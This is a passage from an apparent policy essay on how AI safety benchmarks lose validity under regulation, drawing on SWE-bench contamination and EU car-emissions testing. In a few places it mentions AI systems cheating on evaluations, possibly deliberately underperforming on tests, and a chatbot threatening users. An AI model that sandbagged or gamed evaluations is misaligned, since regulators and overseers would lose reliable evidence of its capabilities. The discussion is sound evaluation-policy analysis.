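Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a company's part in this as a business decision. They write its payoff as

Π = R(s) − C(e_q, e_b) − κ(ℓ)

where R(s) is the reward for a score s, C is the cost of effort spent on real quality (e_q) and on the benchmark alone (e_b), and κ is the cost of influencing what the benchmark contains (ℓ). If the reward grows, for example because a good score now keeps a model on the market, influencing the benchmark becomes more worthwhile. That influence can be hard to detect. A benchmark can leave out the one hazard a company handles badly and still contain no faulty question.

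The law determines whether a company wants a higher or lower score. Training on the questions helps a company's model pass a test of refusals. But if a high score on a test of dangerous capability triggers extra duties, leaked questions would hurt the company by making its model look more dangerous than it is.

### How fast two coding tests lost their value

The best recent evidence on how benchmarks become less useful over time comes from software engineering. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real issue from a public software project, then checks the model's code with tests it can't see. Some of the problems were faulty, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

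Eighteen months later, OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were missing from the description. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name could fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the described task.

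OpenAI audited only the 138 problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for honest improvement.

Models could still gain by remembering answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, and in its reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from a project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced some original repairs or descriptions word for word, and Google's model did so for one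 problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have given hints, but a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

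If that is right, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks. Some tests could accept incomplete repairs, while others rejected correct ones, so no fixed adjustment would make the score accurate.

Saturation would have reduced the value of these benchmarks even without leaks or faulty tests. Esposito and Zhang express how well one question separates the leading models as

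d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c the capability of the leading models and z how exposed the question is to leaks or deliberate preparation. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals capability. Under the exam model that psychologists use, it would be proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. A question that leading models answer correctly 95% of the time then gives about a fifth as much information as one they answer half the time. If half of that remaining value is lost to exposure, a tenth is left.

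Both SWE-bench versions are coding tests on which companies competed for customers and prestige, without risking a fine over their scores. They show that a benchmark can lose its value within two years without any legal pressure, and that careful expert review can miss many faults. They can't show how fast a compliance test would lose its value. Accidental leaks could still occur, and a legal penalty would also give companies a motive to prepare deliberately for the test.

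### When carmakers had to pass a laboratory test

Compliance with vehicle emissions rules has depended on a test. In 2009, after about ten years of little progress under voluntary targets, the EU adopted binding CO2 limits for new cars, with penalties. Technicians measured each type of car on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed sequence of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The controlled setting made results reproducible and comparable between companies, as regulators need.

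Official average emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, and now fell by about 3%. Carmakers met the 2015 target two years early. But emissions on the road exceeded official values by about 8% for cars from 2001 and by 39% for cars from 2017, according to *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019). The study, written mainly by staff of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, used fuel data for about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources, including fuel cards, company fleets and drivers' own logs.

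The gap grew in every source. People who log their fuel may not be typical drivers, but that could explain the trend only if they had become less typical every year. An earlier report in the series found that the gap rose sharply when companies redesigned a model, which suggests they designed new cars with the test in mind. The rules gave companies plenty of freedom to do this. For example, a company could test a car in a warm laboratory with a fully charged battery.

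By 2022, official CO2 emissions from new cars had fallen much more than their emissions on the road. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) compares combustion and hybrid cars built in 2009 and 2022. Official emissions fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre on the old scale, while estimated road emissions fell from 172 to 162, just over a third of the official reduction.

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained illegal software that detected the laboratory emissions test and fully switched on the controls for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, only during the test. US regulators exposed this in 2015 and said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable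 instruments. Repeating the official test would never have revealed the fraud, because the cars passed every time, and these consistent results made the test look trustworthy.

### What the new tests achieved

In response, the EU added tests on public roads from 2017 for nitrogen oxides and some other pollutants. The first binding road limit for nitrogen oxides was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less accurate and partly to give companies time to adapt. This was a compromise between validity and legal certainty, because the road test resembled real driving but a company could be sure of a violation only when the excess was large.

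Regulators introduced a new laboratory test for CO2 but no road limit. The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) began to replace the NEDC in 2017. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quotes Peter Mock of the ICCT warning that the new procedure had its own loopholes, which could let the gap grow again.

The gap did shrink, then grew. The figures below exclude plug-in hybrids.

| Year of car | Laboratory test | Source of road data | Excess over official CO2 |
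|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | Drivers' logs | 4% |
| 2016 | NEDC | Drivers' logs | about 37% |
| 2018 | WLTP | Drivers' logs | about 8% |
| 2021 to 2023 | WLTP | Drivers' logs | 11% to 12% |
| 2021 | WLTP | On-board meters | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | On-board meters | 19% |

These figures come from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026). The on-board meters, required in new cars since 2021, recorded the fuel use of about 8 million vehicles without relying on drivers' reports, and they show a larger gap than drivers' logs do. When logs are used for both the old and new tests, the new test cut the gap by about two thirds. *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim* (Russel, 2024) reports an earlier ICCT calculation that put the gap at 14% for 2022, so estimates from logs depend on the method.

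Plug-in hybrids did much worse. In 2023 their average road emissions were about five times the official value, mainly because the procedure assumes people drive on electricity more than they do. Even a perfect measurement of the engine would therefore give the wrong result. An AI benchmark that measures refusals accurately can fail in the same way if its makers guess wrongly which requests people will send.

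### What other industries can teach

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from transport, aviation and medicine: metrics have to track real-world performance, people have to keep refining them, and institutions have to pay for the work. Car safety testing, for example, began with protecting the people inside. European regulators later widened the idea of a safe car to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists.

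In medicine, harms found after release can change earlier decisions. Reports to a US database helped reveal that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause inflammation of the heart, and health authorities responded with a warning and new dosing advice for boys aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues suggest a similar process for AI. If monitoring showed that a model's code worked but that users often misunderstood and misapplied it, evaluators could add a test of how readable the code is.

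AI models are harder to test than cars because they are built for open-ended use and can give different answers to the same prompt. A more serious difficulty, at least for the gravest risks, is checking test results against what happens in use. A regulator can compare a car's official emissions with the fuel it burns, but no instrument records how many cyberattacks a model has assisted.

Testing institutions also cost money. Weidinger and colleagues note that one run of HELM, a Stanford suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in access fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on advanced chips for the open ones. The fees would have been higher if two companies had not waived theirs.

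### Hiding and replacing the questions

The obvious defence against training on the test is to hide the questions, as AILuminate already does for official grading. Esposito and Zhang want benchmark makers to keep live questions secret while publishing how they write them, who reviews them and when they retire them. Their model predicts that publishing questions lowers a benchmark's validity and that publishing procedures raises it.

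That prediction follows from the model's assumptions, which include leaks from published questions but not the people who find mistakes in them. A SWE-bench test required an unmentioned function name, and outsiders could check this because the test was public. A company fined over a secret test couldn't check it for such mistakes. The authority could let experts appointed by the company inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each question after retiring it. It would still have to trust those experts to keep the questions in use secret.

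Rotating questions limits the damage from a leak, because each set counts only for a short time, but it also makes scores harder to compare. If a model with a true success rate of 50% takes two sets of 200 prompts drawn at random from the same population, its scores could easily differ by up to ten percentage points by chance. If the second set is also slightly harder, the authority may mistake the difference for an improvement in safety. Exam boards repeat some questions in successive papers to put the results on one scale, but those questions are also the most likely to leak.

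Good replacements are also expensive. Esposito and Zhang argue that a question is informative only if it is near the limit of what models can do, so fewer people can write one as models improve. They support this with pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. The professionals' pay premium over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data fit the argument but don't measure the cost of writing a valid safety test, and micro1 has a commercial interest in the idea that experts are scarce.

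### Changing who runs the test, and when

If an independent body runs the test, the company can't choose the best of five results or submit a specially tuned version. The main drawback for validity is that outsiders may know less about how to get the most from the model. With a poor harness, they could underestimate its capability, and the company would have no reason to correct them if a low score spared it extra duties. Independent testing also doesn't solve the problem of questions that have already leaked.

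Unannounced tests make special preparation harder. According to the European Commission, EU law now requires national authorities to check the official CO2 values of cars already in use. An AI regulator could do something similar by opening ordinary accounts and sending prompts to the product that the public uses. This would catch a company that had shown the authority a safer version than the public one. But it would reveal little about what the model can do with its safeguards off, and the company might change the product before anyone could repeat the test. To impose a fine, the authority would need to keep exact records and probably confirm the result in a second test that the company knew about.

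To deal with a benchmark's age, a law could say that its results stop counting after 18 months unless an independent review finds that it still works. Companies would know the date in advance, so they would lose little legal certainty. But any fixed date is a guess. Eighteen months would have been too long for SWE-Bench Pro, while a benchmark of rare hazards that few people train on might last for years. The authority could instead retire a benchmark when leading models score above 90% or reproduce its questions from memory. That would tie retirement more closely to the benchmark's validity, but leave companies unsure how long the rules would last. In either case, if the authority retires a test before its replacement is ready, it will have no test to enforce.

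The EU studies of general-purpose models propose the fastest schedule. Hobbhahn and colleagues want updates every six months for the capability benchmarks used to help decide which models carry extra duties. That doesn't look excessive after what happened to SWE-Bench Pro. Vanschoren would probably extend these updates to safety benchmarks, with a multidisciplinary group of experts adding new tests and phasing out old ones. He also wants the rules to let a better assessment method replace a benchmark altogether.

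Six months is very short for a legal process, however. A company may spend longer than that developing a model, and an investigation could outlast two versions of the benchmark. The experts would have to write, check and defend new questions twice a year. Three reviewers per problem didn't prevent the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and rushed revisions would probably contain more. Reviewing the test every six months and changing it only if there is a problem would be easier to defend than compulsory replacement.

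### A stable rule and a changing test

These remedies all run into the same conflict. A rule needs a stable test, so that companies know what they must achieve and the authority can treat them alike, but the test has to be revised to stay sound, because models improve, questions leak and people start to use the models differently. Suppose a company designs a model to stay under a 5% failure limit, and the model fails on 4% of the current prompts. A month before release, a better set of prompts comes into force, and the model fails on 7% of them. The company can fairly object that it followed the rules it was given. But if the authority keeps the old prompts for that reason, every company will learn to pass them.

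The EU phased in its new car test, applying it to new types of car from September 2017 and to nearly all new cars a year later. The new test gave readings 21% higher on average for the same cars, according to ICCT's *From laboratory to road*, so a car at 118 grams under the old test would come out at about 143. An AI authority could produce a similar conversion by running a dozen models on both versions of a benchmark. But an average conversion is unfair to some companies, and it would favour any model that had memorised the old questions.

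Switching to a new test can also create new ways to cheat. In 2018 the European Commission reported signs that carmakers were declaring higher CO2 values under the new procedure than they had measured. Future limits were to be percentage cuts from the declared values, so inflating them would have made the limits easier to meet. An AI rule that required each company to halve its failure rate on a new benchmark would similarly reward a bad first result.

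The most promising idea from the car case is to keep the test and change the limit. EU law requires the Commission to monitor the on-board meters to ensure official values remain representative, as the European Environment Agency notes. The Commission must also assess a correction mechanism, which Díaz and colleagues recommend. Under this mechanism, if the gap between a carmaker's official and road emissions grew, its future limits would fall in proportion, so designing for the test would bring no lasting advantage.

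An AI regulator could try this with harms that are common enough to count, such as bad medical advice. Suppose the regulator allows a failure rate of up to 5% on a fixed benchmark. A model fails on 3% of the benchmark, while reviewers find failures in 4.5% of a random sample of real conversations. A year later, the benchmark still shows 3% but the reviewers find 6%. The regulator could then lower the limit to 3.75%, which corresponds to the same real failure rate as before, 7.5%. Companies would know the formula in advance and could keep using the same test. However, the reviewers would need access to private conversations, and companies would dispute their judgments. The method also fails for rare and severe harms, because a sample of conversations may not contain a single attempted biological attack. For those harms, the regulator would have to revise the test itself and accept that new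 scores can't be directly compared with old ones.

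## How much validity does a regulatory decision need?

No safety benchmark is perfectly valid, and benchmarks tend to become less valid once companies have to pass them. Regulators have to rely on flawed tests if they are to act at all, but accepting just any test would lead them to approve dangerous models and restrict harmless ones. Philosophers of science call the general form of this problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when you accept or reject a hypothesis, and have debated it since the late 1940s.

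### How sure is sure enough?

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept one have to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He says we would need much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists were, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

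A regulator can write the same idea as a formula. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p, releasing a dangerous model costs M, and needlessly restricting a harmless one costs R. If a restriction prevents the whole loss, restricting the model is cheaper on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × R, which is the same as

p > R / (R + M)

If M is 100 and R is 5, the regulator should restrict any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. If M is 300, the cut-off falls to 1.6%, even though the model and the evidence are the same.

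Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds the same trade-off within research, when scientists choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level gives toxicologists fewer false positives, which lead to needless regulation, but more false negatives, which leave the public exposed. Only a better experiment reduces both kinds of error, but she notes that a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

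Benchmark users also choose which mistake to risk when they set a confidence level, usually without noticing. If a model fails 6 of 200 cyber prompts, for example, a regulator who requires 95% confidence can't conclude that it meets a 5% limit. A regulator who accepts 80% confidence can, because the 80% interval for the model's true failure rate runs from 1.8% to just under 5%. The test results can't determine which confidence level the regulator should use.

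### Can evaluators leave the decision to others?

One objection is that evaluators should report how likely the danger is and let officials weigh the consequences. Jeffrey (1956) defends this division of labour in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. In his example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. No single standard of evidence could suit everyone who uses the result, and benchmark scores have equally varied users.

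Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so has still decided that some evidence is strong enough. The reply is clever but doesn't settle much, because the scientist could report a range or say how doubtful the estimate is.

Douglas has a better answer. She argues that researchers make risky choices long before they have a probability to report, and that officials never see those choices. Her main example is a 1978 study that regulators relied on heavily, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists have since re-examined the slides of the rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. In a 1990 review for the paper industry, seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify some growths and decided by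 majority vote. Dioxins look safer if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless rather than cancerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists couldn't solve this, because the livers from the two highest doses showed other signs of poisoning. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 review.

Graders of cyber benchmarks also encounter borderline cases, such as attack code that would work after a small fix. If they mark all of these as failures, the model gets a lower score, and the regulator sees only the total.

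Betz, in *In defence of the value free ideal*, thinks scientists can avoid such value judgments by stating their uncertainties and wording their findings carefully, as the UN's climate panel does. An evaluator could report, for example, that 62% of answers contained working code and another 9% contained code that an expert could repair within an hour. Similarly, METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of treating the model's cheating. But reporting every version of a result becomes impractical when there are many choices. Ten yes-or-no choices about prompts, grading and software produce 1,024 versions, and someone has to decide which to show the minister. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that, for practical reasons, scientific advisers can't avoid value judgments when they communicate with policymakers.

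*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier, 2021) proposes a compromise in which advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages that serve different goals. An evaluator could do this by publishing scores under both lenient and strict grading and explaining which mistake each makes more likely. For benchmarks, Carrier's compromise seems the most workable of the proposals, provided that officials choose the grading before they know which companies it favours.

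### Suitable, necessary and balanced

EU law limits what a regulator may demand through the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to the evaluations that the AI Act requires of companies. Their article, published in *Science*, came out of workshops held by the EU's AI Office. Several of them work there, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

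An evaluation is suitable if it tells the regulator enough about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues look for four qualities:

- It is realistic if it reflects real conditions, such as the incomplete information and untidy systems that an attacker has to deal with.
- It is sensitive if it registers meaningful changes in a model's performance. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, can't do this.
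- It is specific if it is closely tied to the risk, for example because it tests a step that an attacker would have to take.
- It is rigorous if it follows measurement science, which includes validity and reliability.

All four are matters of degree, and the article leaves regulators to decide case by case, with advice from scientists, how much of each is enough.

An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing time, staff, and intrusion, such as demanding access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupting a service. Mougan and colleagues draw each testing method as a curve because running more tasks or improving the software around the model can make a test both more informative and more expensive. The necessary evaluations lie along the outer edge of all the curves, where a regulator can't learn more without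 imposing a greater burden. Economists call this edge the Pareto frontier.

Comparing two tests is difficult when they are informative in different ways. One might be realistic but have only 40 tasks, while the other has 1,000 artificial ones. If the difference is negligible for the risk at hand, the regulator can treat the tests as equally effective and require only the less burdensome one, but someone has to judge what counts as negligible.

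In the balancing step, the regulator chooses a point on the frontier where the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. It can ask for more when a model looks riskier, and should take the company's size into account. It can also consider whether the company caused its own difficulties, perhaps by leaving only three weeks for testing before a launch. EU courts give regulators some discretion when such a decision depends on a complex technical assessment, so a company would probably need more than a disagreement among experts to overturn a demand for testing.

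Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear, saturated or worrying, an approach similar to Vanschoren's two tiers for the Joint Research Centre. The regulator stops testing when it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk. The precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, is a reason not to stop too early.

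### Three cyber benchmarks

The article illustrates the test with the example of someone who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Researchers have built at least three benchmarks for this ability: HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym. In all three, the model works through tasks in repeated steps in a controlled environment.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Burden | What the result is good for |
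|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit flaws that researchers planted, with the relevant code pointed out | Low, with a simple setup | Screening: failure is informative, but success is only weak evidence of risk |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of attack tasks in conditions like those of security experts | Higher, because evaluators must run several systems together | Showing how far a model gets and how it fails |
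| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest | A realistic estimate with better statistical support |

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each benchmark is necessary at some level of effectiveness, because neither of the other two could provide the same information with less burden. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval first, then ask for BountyBench or even CyberGym if it saw signs of higher risk.

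The reasoning is plausible, but the article gives no figures for the money or time any of the benchmarks requires, and no measurement of how informative each one is. The researchers describe the case as simplified, and its Pareto frontier is a sketch, not a plot of data. The regulator would therefore have no figure to give a company that objected to running CyberGym and fairly asked how much more it would reveal than BountyBench.

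The bar for suitability is also low in this example. Mougan and colleagues say it is arguably enough for a test to be specific and realistic, with no early evidence that it lacks sensitivity or rigour. An unchecked new benchmark would automatically meet that last condition. None of the three covers all of cyber misuse, since they leave out methods such as breaking encryption.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge the main gaps: nobody has determined how much information makes an evaluation suitable, when two evaluations are equally effective, or how to make demanding tests cheaper without losing information. They call the final choice a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". That is accurate, but an official would still not know how to weigh a more realistic test against a cheaper one.

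### What a better test is worth

A regulator can compare tests by expressing the costs of errors and testing in the same unit, such as millions of euros. Suppose 10% of the models that reach the regulator are dangerous, releasing a dangerous one costs 100, and needlessly restricting a harmless one costs 5. These numbers are invented, but the method would work with real ones.

The regulator has two tests available. Test A is crude, costs 0.1 per model, and flags 95% of dangerous models but also 40% of harmless ones. Statisticians would say that its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity, the share of harmless models that it clears, is 0.60. (Mougan and colleagues use the words "sensitive" and "specific" differently.) Test B is realistic and costs 1.5. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. For a single test, the expected cost per model is

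0.1 × (1 − sensitivity) × 100 + 0.9 × (1 − specificity) × 5 + price

For test A, this is 0.50 for missed dangers, 1.80 for needless restrictions and 0.10 for the test, or 2.40 in total. For test B, the same three figures are 1.00, 0.225 and 1.50, or about 2.73 in total.

The regulator can also run test A on every model, run test B only on those that A flags, and restrict the models that both tests flag. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 harmless. Test A flags 95 of the dangerous models and 360 of the harmless ones, so 455 go on to test B. If the tests' errors are independent, B flags an average of 85.5 of the 95 dangerous models and 18 of the 360 harmless ones. The regulator therefore misses 14.5 dangerous models, which cost 1,450, and needlessly restricts 18 harmless ones, which cost 90. Testing costs 100 for A and 682.5 for B. The total is 2,322.5, or about 2.32 per model.

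| Option | Missed dangers | Needless restrictions | Testing | Total | Total if a miss costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model untested | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Restrict every model untested | 0 | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Test A | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 3.40 |
| Test B | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.50 | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| Test A, then B if A flags the model | 1.45 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 2.32 | 5.22 |

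If the regulator can afford only one test, A is the better choice, even though it classifies only 63.5% of models correctly and B classifies 94.5%. B is more accurate because it clears more of the harmless models, but mistakes on those models cost little, so the extra accuracy isn't worth B's higher price. Using both tests costs slightly less overall than using A alone.

If a miss costs 300, test A alone is best, and using both tests is worse than restricting every model without testing. Of the original 1,000 models, A flags and B clears 9.5 dangerous ones and 342 harmless ones, so 2.7% of this group is dangerous. When a miss costs 100, the cut-off for restriction is 4.8%, so the regulator can release these models. When a miss costs 300, the cut-off is 1.6%, so the regulator should restrict every model that A flags, whatever B shows. Test B then can't change the decision, so there is no reason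 to run it.

With these tests and prices, the cheapest policy depends on the cost of a miss as follows:

| Cost of a miss | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 10 | Release every model untested |
| About 10 to 108 | Test A, then B if A flags the model |
| About 108 to 520 | Test A alone |
| Above about 520 | Restrict every model untested |

Nobody can estimate the cost of a major cyberattack precisely enough to distinguish 100 from 110. This hardly matters near the point where one policy becomes better than the other, because the two cost almost the same there. But larger differences matter more, so an official who thinks a miss costs 50 will want a different policy from one who thinks it costs 1,000, even if they agree on how valid both tests are.

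The result also depends on the tests. If B cost less than about 0.76 instead of 1.5, the regulator should use B alone when a miss costs 100, so making realistic tests cheaper could be as useful as making them more accurate. B alone would also be the best choice if A became saturated. If models improved until A flagged 90% of the harmless ones, A alone would cost 4.65, more than restricting every model without testing. The result also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A dangerous model escapes the two-step procedure if either test misses it, so the procedure works worst when the tests miss different models. If they did, and also raised false alarms on the same harmless models, the procedure's cost would rise from 2.32 to 2.51, and A alone would be cheaper.

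### Can any benchmark certify a model?

Nobody knows the sensitivity or specificity of real benchmarks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks therefore can't show that a model is safe to release. It contrasts AI tests with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes well enough to infer that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, and a model that refuses a request in one wording may comply in another.

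To demonstrate this, they took 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench 2024 and wrapped each in 20 slightly different sets of instructions, without changing the request itself. They gave the resulting prompts to 11 models and had another model grade the 35,200 responses. Changes as small as switching from lower to upper case could turn a refusal into compliance. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between wordings, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

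A small amount of inconsistency can produce a five-point range. If a model responded at random to 18 of the 160 requests and treated the rest the same way every time, 20 wordings would typically produce a range of about that size. A regulator could also account for the variation by testing many wordings and reporting the worst result. The deeper objection would remain that evaluators don't know what else besides wording affects a model's behaviour. A stable average also wouldn't help someone in distress whose wording got a harmful answer.

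Stanovsky and colleagues would replace benchmarks with rules about how people use AI. In high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, a human would have to supervise the system, and auditors would examine its real outputs. Lower-risk products would carry warnings like those on hazardous household chemicals. These rules make sense for a hospital but do little about cyberattacks, because attackers would ignore both the supervision requirement and the warnings. Human oversight also needs evidence that it works, because supervisors can end up approving whatever the machine suggests, as the team acknowledges.

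They are right that a benchmark can't certify safety, but most regulatory decisions don't need it to. In the invented example, a model that passes test A still has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. That risk is too high to call the model safe, but it is well below the 4.8% cut-off, so the regulator can reasonably release it. The objection is more serious if test A's sensitivity is much lower in practice than in the laboratory. If it falls below about 74%, using the test would be a worse choice than restricting every model without testing.

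### Stating the assumptions

A regulator can't easily find out whether a test's sensitivity is 95% or 70%. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within ten percentage points, it would need roughly 35 models already known to be dangerous. For the gravest risks, that many dangerous models will hopefully never exist, so the regulator has to estimate sensitivity from assumptions about how the test relates to real attacks.

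*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish these assumptions and have outside experts review them. Three apply to existing models: that evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. Seven more concern predictions about future models, including the assumption that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop. The plan to use HonestCyberEval for screening depends on the assumption about test tasks, because a model's failure on the benchmark is informative only if a model that can't exploit a planted flaw also couldn't exploit a real one by some other route.

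Barnett and Thiergart believe developers may be able to justify the three assumptions for human attackers, whose methods security experts understand. They don't see how anyone could currently justify them for autonomous AI systems, which might find routes that humans wouldn't or deliberately do badly on tests. They propose stopping development if the justification is inadequate, and for high-risk systems they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". By their account, nobody could meet that standard for autonomous systems today, so the rule would in effect halt development of those systems. That might be the right policy if the possible harm is large enough, just as restricting every model gave the lowest total loss when the loss from a miss was above 520, but it needs a defence on those grounds. The requirement to publish assumptions is useful even to a regulator who rejects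 the halt.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a more flexible procedure. An institution would write a "validity case" for each claim involved before relying on an AI system's output for a decision with serious consequences. They address decisions about people, in fields such as hiring and health care, rather than dangerous capabilities.

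In their main example, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they would leave within a year. Managers also take a low score as a sign that someone isn't diligent. The employer is making three claims: that the model predicts who will leave, that a low score shows a lack of diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves hiring. The model has a good record among past employees, but this supports only the first claim, and only for people the employer chose to hire. The assessor should make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence. The employer should also hold off on automatic rejection until it has evidence about applicants in general and about the effects of the policy.

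An assessor can reach one of four findings. If a claim has no clear meaning, the institution must reformulate or drop it. If the evidence is too thin, it must gather more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold, because the evidence needed depends on the claim, how serious errors would be and whether anyone could reverse them.

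They also explain why a larger test doesn't always help. If o stands for everything that evaluators record and z for a hidden quality, any account of how the two are related has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) is how often each pattern of results occurs, and q(z | o) is what someone assumes the results reveal about the hidden quality. Different assumptions can fit the recorded results equally well. If a model fails nearly all of the 200 cyber prompts, it may be unable to write attack code, or it may have held back. Ten thousand more prompts of the same kind wouldn't show which, but a different kind of evidence might, such as its score after further training meant to bring out its full ability. Without that evidence, Mukundan and colleagues would ask whether the same action is justified under both explanations. Monitoring how people use the model would be justified under both,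 but exempting it from further testing would not.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in validity cases. Nobody has shown that they improve decisions, and a company can fill in the forms without good evidence. They would also need assessors who understand both the measurement and the subject, and regulators already struggle to find such people. The main advantage of validity cases over a single pass mark is that they let regulators accept the same benchmark result as enough for a modest decision but not for a drastic one.

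### Must regulation wait for better evidence?

Some policymakers want strong evidence of harm before they regulate. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that could come up in court. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco industry spent years asking for more research in order to delay regulation.

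"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. The paper accepts that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but considers it a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. It lists 15 such policies, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the UK and the US federal government one each. California's SB 53 has since introduced several at state level.

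Casper and colleagues' targets include a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues find its recommendations too vague to act on, and object that it didn't list five authors' ties to companies. The website later added a notice that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Mougan and colleagues cite a 2025 *Science* article on the same subject, by Bommasani and others, for the view that policy should rest on evidence and that researchers need to produce it faster, but note that the article doesn't address how much testing a regulator may legally require.

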